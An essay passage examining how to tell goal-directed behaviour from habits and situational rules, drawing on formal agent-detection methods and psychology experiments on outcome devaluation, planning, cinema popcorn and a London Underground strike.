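When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. In another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds in favour of an agent were still almost 100,000 to one. This supports the reply to Salamon that people can have a goal and pursue it badly. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" described its path far better than the goal of avoiding walls did.

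In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description came out as more probable when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but the agent description was far more probable once they allowed for occasional changes. Assuming that goals never change could mislead us about people too. A man who trains as a lawyer, gives it up and opens a bakery may look as if he has no goals, when he has had two.

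We can make the same kind of comparison for a driver on her way to the office, using invented numbers. Suppose eight rules such as "turn left at the bridge" describe her usual route, and each takes 5 bits, for a total of 40. Alternatively, we can describe the route with a goal and a map of the town. The goal, to reach the office by the shortest open route, takes 10 bits and the map takes 60, for a total of 70. We halve a description's initial probability for each extra bit, so the rules start out much more probable. On ordinary days both descriptions predict the same turns, so observing her drive doesn't change the odds.

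Now the council starts closing roads, one at a time. The driver hears about each closure in advance and takes the shortest way round. The goal and the map predict this without any additions, but we have to add three rules, totalling 15 bits, to the list for each closure.

| Roads closed so far | Rules | Goal and map | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 bits | 70 bits | About a billion to one for the rules |
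| 1 | 55 bits | 70 bits | About 33,000 to one for the rules |
| 2 | 70 bits | 70 bits | Even |
| 3 | 85 bits | 70 bits | About 33,000 to one for the goal |
| 4 | 100 bits | 70 bits | About a billion to one for the goal |

The starting odds depend on how we count the information in the map. If we leave it out, because anyone can buy a map, the goal takes only 10 bits and is favoured by a billion to one before any road closes. Nothing the driver has done supports those odds, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from ordinary days. But however we count the map, each closure multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by the same factor, about 33,000.

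The rules also do much better if the council puts up diversion signs that mark the shortest way round, because one extra rule, "follow the yellow signs", then covers every closure. If that rule takes 10 bits, the list stays at 50 bits, shorter than the goal with its map, however many roads the council closes. To learn whether the driver has a goal, we need closures that have no signs and differ too much for one general rule to cover.

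### Changing what an act achieves

Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, see two problems with this. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is so short that citing a goal can't shorten it. A system may also serve a purpose by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, but it doesn't have that goal, since it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

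In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. If it chooses to go right, it gets there with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the left. Choosing left works the same way in reverse. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten instead, a mouse that wants the cheese should go left once it has learned of the change, while a mouse that only has the rule "go right" will keep going right.

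The same method can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose it gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it wanted only the cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is. If it still adapts to the ice to reach the right-hand square, it wants to be there for some other reason. We could test Ruth the same way by telling her that the medical schools will ignore her exam score. If she still changes how she studies whenever the examiners change the marking scheme, she has come to want the score itself. Psychologists do something similar in the laboratory with outcome devaluation, which makes the result of a trained act worthless.

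By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a rule that a culture has selected because it works might count as an agent together with the culture that selected it. If the rule stops working, the culture may adapt over a few generations even though the people who follow the rule do not.

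Kenton and colleagues think their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when they hear that the consequences of their actions have changed. This is surely right in a broad sense, but the mouse may learn about the change through repeated trials, and a person with only habits would also change her behaviour after the old act had failed often enough. To tell goals from habits, we need to know how soon she changes, because someone with a goal can change the first time, as soon as she knows that the old act no longer works.

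Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to this method too. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right goals if, among other things, agents always choose what serves their goals best. This assumption excludes the Dan who wants to gain weight and plans in reverse, but also the Dan who wants to lose weight and eats biscuits at midnight.

### Is a good prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if a description in terms of goals predicts someone's behaviour reliably and well, it is true, and there is no further question about whether she "really" has the goals. As Orseau and colleagues explain, he distinguished between predicting a system from physics, which he called the *physical stance*, and treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the *intentional stance*. Physics works better for a falling stone, because saying that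 the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a person, beliefs and desires work far better than physics.

Dennett's intentional stance deals with some of the earlier problems. Shah's function *U* predicts nothing, because we have to know what someone would do before we can write it down. Alexander's robot seems to want less blue in the world, but that description fails to predict its behaviour when it meets a hologram. And since the intentional stance treats people as rational, it rules out a Dan who always chooses what serves his wants worst. Treating people as rational is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann think we need.

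The usual objection is that Dennett's view would credit a chess program with wants. We predict its moves by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules, and for a strong program no other method works nearly as well. Alexander makes a similar point about the computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV*. He could never work out its next move from its code, but he can predict that it will attack an undefended city on its border. He still thinks it only executes its program and talk of its goals is a convenient simplification.

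A defender of Dennett can accept that the chess program wants, in a narrow sense, to win. If we block one line of attack, it finds another, as Romeo does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI, calls this kind of agency functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not what it feels. Someone who finds it absurd that a chess program wants anything may be thinking of the feelings that go with human wants, such as the misery of losing.

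But the objection doesn't depend on feelings. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well even without searching ahead, just by responding to each position with a move. A full list of its responses would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well, so on Dennett's view it wants to win. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained network like this is generally not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its moves had different effects. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would play as before.

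A person could be like the network. She might have absorbed so many good rules from her culture that we could predict nearly everything she does by assuming that she wants a career and a happy family, although no thought of either ever affects her choices. Dennett would say that she has these goals. She doesn't have them in the sense of goals that cause her behaviour, but we would find this out only when one of her rules stopped serving a goal and she followed it anyway.

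## Laboratory experiments on habits and planning

In ordinary life, years may pass before one of a person's rules stops serving her goals. Psychologists can make this happen within days, and they first learned how with rats.

### Spoiling the reward

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure for outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat until it wants no more or by making it ill after it has eaten some. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

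Withholding the pellets makes this a test of goals. If they kept coming, even a rat acting only from habit would learn from the nasty pellets to press less. Without them, pressing can't teach the rat anything new about spoiled pellets, so if it presses less from the start, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. In the classic work of Adams (1982) and Dickinson (1985), rats pressed less after moderate training, but after extensive training they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, so pressing seemed to begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit.

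The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as tasty as before but makes pressing the lever unnecessary, because pellets now arrive just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should slow down as it learns this, while a rat with a strong habit should keep pressing for longer.

De Houwer (2019) explains in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that both tests are better at finding goals than at ruling them out. If spoiling the food changes what the rat does, we can be fairly sure that a representation of the food helped cause the behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the rat may have a habit, but the experimenters may also have failed to spoil the food, tested too few rats, or spoiled something the rat wasn't working for.

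### Trying to give people a habit

For years only one experiment had produced the same shift in people just by training them longer. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain abstract images. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it, like Dickinson's rats.

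De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to get a similar result. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists. A rectangle on the left of the screen signalled a coming shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by quickly pressing a left pedal. The right side worked the same way. Some students practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the student so. On average, students' response rate fell by 74 percentage points for that wrist's signal and by only 2 for the other. The extra practice made no significant difference.

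In an experiment that used unpleasant noises instead of shocks, 72 people practised each signal for up to 96 rounds over two days. Those with the most practice were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much. In a third experiment, 43 people in Amsterdam earned coins by pressing the right key for each picture. They practised with some pictures 160 times and with others 32 times. Then a pretend stock-market crash gave some coins a negative value. The last two experiments used Tricomi's task. People sometimes kept responding for things they no longer wanted, especially in the last two experiments, but longer training did not increase this in any of the five.

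These results seem to support the view that people have goals, but someone who only followed rules would also have done well in some of the experiments. The experimenters told the students with the electrodes that their only task was now to avoid the other shock. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, a student asks what someone like her does in an experiment, and concludes that she should follow the instructions. A rat can't pass the test that way because it can't understand instructions. The snack experiments are less open to this explanation, because the participants' own fullness was supposed to make the snack unappealing.

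Pool and colleagues therefore repeated the snack experiment across several laboratories. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses this study and another attempt by Gera and colleagues, who put participants in a brain scanner as Tricomi had. In both studies, people cut back on the devalued snack about as much after three days of training as after one.

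Most participants in both groups, however, hadn't cut back at all, and a minority accounted for the drop in the averages. Pool, Gera and their colleagues concluded that the task is so good at creating habits that one day is enough. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of the people who hadn't cut back still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could have been collecting it for later. They might also have hoped to do well in the experiment, or pressed because they were bored.

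To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money in an experiment with 107 students at the University of Málaga. After training, one of the two rewards became a loss, which participants had little reason to collect for later. One day and three days of training again gave similar results, but this time most participants cut back on pressing for the devalued reward. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalyzed the data from the snack studies and found that people had persisted more where the devaluation had worked less well.

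This makes leftover wanting the better explanation, but not the only one. Losing money is also a stronger reason to resist a habit than being full, so some people with habits may have tried harder to resist them when money was at stake. But if habits formed in a single day, we would still need to explain why two more days of practice did not make them stronger.

Contingency degradation has not revealed the missing habits either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had 50 students press keys for coins while different shapes appeared on a screen. During training, pressing in a given second brought a reward with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought nothing. In the test, pressing still paid with probability 0.6, but not pressing now paid with probability 0.9. The usual measure of how much an act helps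 is

Δ*P* = *P*(reward | press) − *P*(reward | no press)

which fell from 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. In a two-minute block, a student who pressed every second could now expect 72 rewards, and one who sat still could expect 108.

The students had trained for 24 blocks with one shape and 6 with another. Before the change, they pressed in about 90% of the seconds for either shape. Afterwards, they pressed in 38% of the seconds for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other. The data favoured no effect of practice by about seven to one, and two further experiments also found no effect.

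Nobody had told these students about the change, so they weren't just obeying instructions. But they could learn during the test that not pressing paid better, and someone with only habits would eventually learn that too. The students also disagreed widely about whether pressing was helping or hurting them, so some of those who kept pressing may not have noticed that it was costing them money.

### The first second

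People might form habits in these experiments but suppress them before they show. If so, habits should appear when people have no time to think. Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which participants practised extensively at pressing a different key for each Phoenician letter they were shown. The experimenters then changed the correct keys. Participants learned the new keys easily and used them when they had time, but went back to the old ones when they had to answer very fast.

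*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set much more than the other favoured it when they answered in about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely disappeared in answers that took two and a half to three seconds. If the extra practice had weakened people's ability to pursue goals in general, it should have affected their slow answers too.

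Time pressure does not always bring out an effect of practice. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, the psychologists Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which players on a skateboard collect ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Players have to work out which vehicle carries which ice cream and have 0.6 seconds to decide whether to press for it. Before each round, they learn which ice creams will earn or lose points. They therefore have to think about what each press brings, whereas players of the older games could do well by memorising which key went with which picture.

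In the test, Watson and colleagues compared two kinds of ice cream that players should leave alone: those that used to be worth collecting and those that never had been. Players wrongly pressed more often for ice creams that used to be worth collecting, as we would expect if they had learned to press when they saw the vehicle. But in the first experiment (28 players analyzed), tripling the practice did not increase these slips, although it made the responses feel more automatic.

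Distracting people or making them anxious may have a similar effect to hurrying them. Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) suspect that people in experiments make few slips because they actively keep their goals in mind. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, they report that burdening people's working memory makes them rely more on habits and less on goals. The timing of the distraction may matter, since *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found that distraction during training did not strengthen habits. Wood and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schwabe and Wolf in which people under stress stuck with a familiar choice after it stopped paying, while others looked for something better. The familiar choice later began to pay again, and the stressed people earned more.

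Some habits show up even when people aren't rushed. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, hungry people learned to choose carrots whenever they saw a certain abstract image. Later they could choose M&Ms instead. People who had practiced a lot were more likely to stick with carrots when the image was on the screen than when it wasn't. An abstract image seems unlikely to make someone want to eat more healthily, so this looks like a real situational rule.

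Still, in experiments that compared fast and slow answers, a few seconds were usually enough for people to do what they currently wanted. People have much longer than that to decide whether to apply to medical school. The results are more worrying for decisions people make without stopping to think, such as signing the same contract renewal every spring because the form arrives.

### Can a slip serve a goal?

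A woman sets out one Saturday for the shops on the far side of town and finds herself outside her office. Most psychologists would call this a habit. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habits, too, are driven by goals. They say that habits do change when their results become less valuable or less likely, but more slowly, because people pay little attention to the consequences of routine actions. If a habit continues after its original goal is gone, they think it has probably become attached to another one.

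Kruglanski and Szumowska explain driving to the office when one meant to go to the shops as a conflict between two goals. Getting into the car activates the goal of going to work, which overrides the goal of going to the shops. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, finds this explanation ingenious but wonders what it predicts that the usual account does not. Kruglanski and Szumowska also suggest that a well-entrenched goal to read words explains the Stroop effect, in which people trying to name the colour of the ink can't help reading the word "green" printed in red. Neuroskeptic does not see how anyone could tell such a goal from an automatic response.

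Wood and colleagues again object, as they did about the professor and his closed doorway, that nobody can test such a theory. They discuss a field experiment in which Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers stale or fresh popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, but regular popcorn eaters ate the stale popcorn anyway, although they said they disliked it. De Houwer suggested that regular popcorn eaters may feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn, so even eating stale popcorn would serve a goal. Wood and colleagues answer that these people should then have said they liked it better.

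That answer seems too quick, since someone can value a ritual and dislike the food, as many people do with communion wafers. A better reply would be to test whether regular popcorn eaters who do not care about having popcorn with a film also eat it when it is stale. De Houwer accepts the general point, writing that if further studies don't support the proposed goal, we should conclude that the behaviour is a habit rather than insist that some goal must be behind it.

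In the earlier paper *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues tried to show that the missing goal can be found. They argue that devaluation is a valid test only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcome that might control the behaviour. They examined a popular game in which players press keys to obtain pictures of fruit, some of which earn points. Players often keep pressing for a fruit after it loses its value, which researchers had taken for a habit. But the players may have been playing for points all along and hardly thinking about the fruit. When the experimenters changed which responses earned points, the players adjusted.

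Wood and colleagues obtained the data from these three studies and examined the players' response times. A player with a habit of pressing left who now has to press right should be slower even when she gets it right, because she has to hold back the old response. Players were slower on the items designed to encourage habits. In the fitted model, the gap began at about a fifth of a second and closed after about 36 trials, the length of the test.

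In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* (2023), De Houwer and colleagues called this reanalysis misleading and said that a more fine-grained analysis supports goal-directed accounts. Wood and colleagues had compared the habit items with two other kinds of item combined, and noted that one kind differed less from the habit items than the other did. They also admitted that the players had practised all the items extensively, which makes the comparison less clear. A delay of a fifth of a second shows that something was interfering with the new response, but it could be either an old habit or an old belief about which key earns points.

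Buabang, Koester and colleagues (2021) develop this second possibility in *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*. They propose that a person who slips may be choosing the act she expects to get her what she wants, but basing that expectation on what used to be true. Researchers could test this by asking people what they expected when they slipped. When researchers repeated Hardwick's experiment with such a measure, hurried participants made mistakes about the results of their responses as well as about the keys. This fits the proposal, although someone who presses a key out of habit might also expect whatever usually follows it. Later in 2023, Wood and Mazar replied to Buabang and colleagues in *Habits are not goal-dependent*.

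William James's test might help here. Suppose the woman who meant to go shopping is driving absent-mindedly towards her office when she meets a closed road. If she finds another way to the office before she remembers the shops, getting to work was a goal, however briefly she had it. If she only had a habit of turning at certain corners, the closure should leave her stuck until she starts thinking. But the closed road may itself make her pay attention, which would spoil the test.

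Either way, whatever takes her to the office on a Saturday is not the kind of lasting goal that matters for her life as a whole. On Kruglanski and Szumowska's account, getting into the car activates the goal, and she drops it as soon as she notices where she is. They may be right that every habit has a goal behind it, but if that goal lasts only as long as the situation, someone who thinks people follow situational rules could accept most of what they say.

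### Planning two steps ahead

Most of these experiments pit a practised response against a new one. Pursuing a goal such as becoming a doctor also requires planning, which means choosing an action because of what it will make possible later. The best-known laboratory test of planning is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

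On the first screen, a player picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On screen X or Y, the player picks again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning which screen is better to reach.

Suppose she picks A, lands on Y against the odds, and wins. If she only keeps track of how rewarding each act has been, she will lean towards A again, because A came before a win. If she plans, she will reason that Y is good and that B is the better way to get there. For example, suppose X and Y were each worth 0.5 to her and the win raises Y to 0.6. The values of the first symbols are then

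A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

so she should switch to B, although she has just won after choosing A.

| What happened last time | Someone who repeats what paid leans towards | A planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| A led to X, and she won | A | A |
| A led to X, and she lost | B | B |
| A led to Y, and she won | A | B |
| A led to Y, and she lost | B | A |

The two kinds of player differ only after an unlikely move from the first screen to the second. Daw's 17 players seemed to use both methods. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for someone who repeats whatever won, but the effect also depended on whether the move to the second screen had been a likely one, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods, and many researchers later used the task to measure how much a given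 person plans.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They showed that someone who only plans can seem to mix planning with repeating rewarded choices if she misunderstands the game. For example, a player who believes that A brings luck on whichever screen it leads to will choose A again after any win with it, which is a sensible plan based on a false belief. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many players do misunderstand the task in important ways. When they explained it in more detail, people's choices showed little or no sign of simply repeating what had been rewarded.

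So a mistaken belief can look like a habit here, as it can in the money experiment and perhaps in Hardwick's. The results are good evidence that ordinary people can plan in a small two-step world when they understand it, but we can't infer from them how often people plan when nobody has explained the world to them.

### Keeping a goal when a better one appears

In experiments that Holton and colleagues review, people are slow to give up a goal when another offers more, whereas a player who cared only about her winnings would switch immediately. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some saw what each goal would require before they chose, and others only afterwards. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal once they saw what each would require.

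Merely choosing a goal was enough to make these participants stick to it. Such behaviour is commonly explained by the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project because they don't want to waste what they have put into it. That explanation doesn't apply here, because the participants hadn't yet put anything into either goal.

In another study, participants moved step by step towards a goal of their choice while its value and the values of the alternatives kept changing, so they should sometimes have switched. As they got closer to the goal, they paid less attention to what the alternatives were worth, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. People who were more committed were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

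This pattern is hard to explain by a simple rule such as "carry on with what you chose", because someone with only that rule would carry on even if her goal lost its value. In effect, the participants passed a devaluation test on a goal they had picked themselves. But they did not behave like people who maximise a utility function over the rewards on offer. Suppose my goal is worth 50 points and the alternative 45. If mine drops to 40 or the alternative rises to 55, switching gains me 5 points either way. A maximiser would treat the two changes alike, but these participants were more sensitive to a drop in the value of their own goal.

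Holton and colleagues add that people are often stubborn about a goal but flexible about how to reach it. Someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to a second shop if the first has no lasagne sheets, even though she could make a curry instead. Romeo likewise looks for another way to reach Juliet when a wall blocks his path.

Stubbornness can also make people keep pursuing a goal after it stops serving its purpose. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Someone may join a game of football to see friends and get some exercise, but once the game starts, he wants to win. During play, this is more useful than a general wish for health because it helps him decide where to kick the ball. But if he twists his ankle and keeps playing, winning no longer serves his reasons for joining. It has become something he wants for its own sake, at least until the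 game ends, like a goal that someone has reduced to a score.

### From three days to thirty years

Experimenters choose most of the goals in these studies, and few participants would care about collecting an abstract coin if nobody had asked them to. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a game in which 175 people each chose 144 times which of six potions to brew. Nobody paid them extra for learning the recipes or told them that a test would follow, but they gradually explored and learned, in different ways. People do not need an outside reward to adopt a goal, although this game doesn't show whether they would still have that goal a week later.

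Laboratories also make it hard for habits to form. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* claims to have found a way to create them, and explains why others have struggled. Everyday habits develop over weeks or months of practice and depend heavily on familiar surroundings. De Wit's most practised pictures appeared 160 times, whereas someone who has driven to the same office 220 days a year for five years has made the same turns 1,100 times, often while thinking about something else. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people rely on habit in daily life.

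Even very strong habits would not explain most major life choices, because habits need repetition and people choose a profession, a spouse or a country to live in only a few times. If Ruth applies to medical school because surgeons' daughters do, she is following a rule she learned by watching others rather than by repetition. Experiments that train people to press a key provide little evidence about such rules. The failure of the snack experiments to produce habits is therefore little evidence against March and Olsen's theory or that of Leibo and colleagues.

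Testing a goal that someone has held for decades would require making its object worthless and then seeing what she does before she has time to learn new behaviour. No experimenter can do this, but it sometimes happens by chance. Suppose a man has saved £200 a month for twenty years to buy a cottage by the sea, and then reads that the cliff is collapsing and nobody will ever live there again. If he cancels the payment that week, or starts looking at cottages further along the coast, he was saving for that cottage or something like it. If the payments continue, they may be a habit. But by then he could also be saving for his old age, his children or his peace of mind, and he may not be sure which.

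## Everyday behaviour when circumstances change

Researchers can't stage many of the events that would show whether a person keeps pursuing a goal when circumstances change. But people's surroundings often change anyway, and some researchers have recorded what the same people did before and after.

### Students who change university

For *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) surveyed 115 students about a month before and a month after they transferred to Texas A&M University. The students said how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, and where and with whom they did so. They also rated, from 1 to 9, how far they intended to do each at the new university. Wood and colleagues scored each habit by multiplying its frequency by the stability of its setting, each rated from 0 to 3. A student who exercised nearly every day scored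 9 if it was in the same gym and 3 if it was rarely in the same place.

If a student exercises to keep fit, she should look for a new gym when she changes universities, and how much she exercises should depend on how much she wants to. If she exercises because she passes the gym at five o'clock, she should stop when she no longer passes one. But if there is also a gym on her way home from the new university, she should keep exercising whether or not she wants to.

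The same student could act like a rule-follower in a familiar gym and like someone with a goal in an unfamiliar one. Among students with strong exercise habits who felt that their circumstances had hardly changed, those with firmer intentions did not exercise more. Among students with equally strong habits who felt that their circumstances had changed a lot, each extra point of intention went with roughly half a standard deviation more exercise. Students with weak habits followed their intentions either way.

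Each of the three activities was analysed with four measures of change, and this full pattern was statistically significant in only three of the twelve analyses. In four more, one of them borderline, old habits weakened in new circumstances but intentions did not clearly guide behaviour instead. Wood and colleagues suspect that these students were temporarily following their moods and the people around them, which is closer to what the rule view predicts.

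Newspaper reading fits the rule view best. Students with a strong habit of reading the paper read it less if their new roommates' reading differed from that of their old ones, whether the new roommates read more or less. Someone who reads the paper for the news has little reason to read it less because a roommate reads it more, unless the roommate makes it harder to get hold of.

These findings rest on what students reported about themselves. A student who goes to the gym every day may conclude that she intends to go, and her intention would then seem to guide her behaviour when it only follows it. But students with undisturbed habits should have drawn the same conclusion, and their intentions and behaviour were hardly related. Wood and colleagues also checked whether the move had changed what students intended to do. It often had, but no more for students with strong habits than for the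 rest, so this can't explain why strong habits in particular broke down.

The students' intentions to exercise changed a lot, which is awkward for the view that people have lasting goals. Before the move, the students reported whether they intended to exercise at the new university, and two months later they reported their current intentions. The two answers had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with about 0.5 for reading newspapers and watching television. The correlation was low partly because most students reported a firm intention to exercise both times, which left few differences between them to correlate. Still, some of the intentions that guided behaviour after habits were broken may have been only a few weeks old.

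A change of setting can also help people make changes they have wanted to make for years. Wood and colleagues cite a study by Heatherton and Nichols, who collected people's accounts of trying to change their lives. About 36% of the successful attempts involved moving to a new place, compared with 13% of the failed ones. Perhaps the move removed the cues for the old behaviour, though people determined enough to change their lives may also be more willing to move.

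### Popcorn outside the cinema

Regular popcorn eaters will eat stale popcorn at the cinema even though they dislike it. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old while they watched fifteen minutes of trailers. They gave the same popcorn to another 60 people, who watched music videos in a meeting room. They weighed the boxes before and after.

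Someone who eats popcorn because it tastes good should leave stale popcorn in both a cinema and a meeting room, whereas someone with the rule "at the cinema, eat popcorn" should eat it at the cinema and be choosier in the meeting room. At the cinema, people with weak popcorn habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. People with strong habits ate about 10 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the meeting room, people with strong habits ate 23 points less when it was stale, so they could respond to the taste outside the cinema.

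This contrast is uncertain. The margin of error around the 10 points includes a drop of 23, the same as in the meeting room, and the statistical test of the whole pattern only just reached significance (*p* = 0.043).

A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely at the cinema. Some had to hold the box so that they ate with the hand they didn't normally use. With their usual hand, people with strong habits ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh. With the other hand, they ate about 13 points less stale popcorn than fresh, a borderline result. One suggestion is that regulars eat stale popcorn because a film feels incomplete without it. If so, switching hands should not have made them pickier, since they were still watching trailers in a cinema. Using the other hand is awkward, but that applies equally to fresh popcorn, so awkwardness alone should not make people eat less of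 only the stale.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that a situational rule can override what people want at that moment. They are hardly evidence about lasting goals, because few people have long-term goals that involve popcorn. They would be better evidence about such goals if the regulars had been trying for years to lose weight.

### A strike on the London Underground

Many London commuters faced the same problem as the driver whose bridge closes when a strike shut 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who commuted every working morning for about two weeks before the strike and a week after it. The sample included only people who also travelled on at least one strike day, so the study doesn't show how many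 commuters stayed at home.

All the stations were open again on 7 February. A commuter with only the rule "go in at Richmond, come out at St James's Park" should have gone back to her old route, because everything that used to trigger the rule had returned. A commuter whose goal was an easy journey to work should have gone back only if the old route was easier than any she had found during the strike.

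Before the strike, 6,946 of these commuters had made exactly the same journey on all ten working mornings. Larcom and colleagues checked their journeys on 14 February, a week after the strike. Some of these commuters would have changed their journey by then even without a strike, so the researchers compared those who had changed during the strike with those who had not. The share making a different journey from their pre-strike one was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed during the strike.

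People who changed their journey during the strike may have been readier to change in general. Commuters had no control over which stations closed, so we can instead compare those whose usual first or last station closed with everyone else. That gap is 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the comparison counts people as unaffected if only the station where they changed trains had closed.

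A small minority found a new route during the strike and kept it. Two days is little time to form a habit, and some commuters seem to have compared their options. One, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations for a while afterwards, and then settled on Elverson Road. That looks like someone choosing a means to an end. On average, the affected commuters saved about 20 seconds per journey. If the 5% or so who switched account for the whole saving, they each saved six or seven minutes per journey.

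But commuters could have found these routes at any time. Larcom and colleagues estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380 to a commuter, so a careful optimiser would have refused to try another route for one morning only if the attempt cost her more than that. They conclude that commuters "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for stopping a search once an option is good enough. In the published version, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems are a little more cautious, saying that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

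Anna Salamon's complaint applies here too, but the evidence gives some support to the reply that people can pursue a goal badly. The London tube map distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. The strike had larger lasting effects in areas where the distortion is worse. Commuters misled by the map had more to learn, and some changed what they did once they learned it. Correcting a false belief about distance would change their behaviour in this way only if they cared how long the journey took.

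Either theory can explain the roughly 95% who didn't switch. Some already had the best route and others were probably following a habit, but the travel records look the same in both cases.

### How much of the day is habit

Rush-hour travel is unusually repetitive, but much of the rest of daily life is repetitive too. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes research in which people recorded every hour what they were doing and thinking. About 43% of their actions were ones they did almost daily and usually in the same setting, often while thinking about something else.

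Many of these repeated acts still serve ends that people value. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) give the example of brushing one's teeth. For *How Habitual Is Everyday Life?* (2025), Amanda Rebar and colleagues asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, several times a day for a week. People had started about 65% of what they were doing out of habit, and about 46% of all their behaviour was both habitual and in line with what they intended. So on most occasions when habit started an act, the person also meant to do it. We would expect this if people acquire habits while pursuing goals, but also if they infer from their habits that they must have had a goal. Wood and Rünger think both happen.

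They also cite a review of 64 studies by Ouellette and Wood, which found that intentions predict behaviour better for things people do only occasionally, such as getting a flu jab, than for things they can do regularly, such as wearing a seat belt. Applying to medical school is also something people do only occasionally, so a count of hours exaggerates how much habits matter to the course of someone's life.

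### Honesty in one place and another

Psychologists have also compared what a person does in different settings, rather than following one act as its setting changes. Most of this research is about *traits*, which are lasting tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as honestly or sociably.

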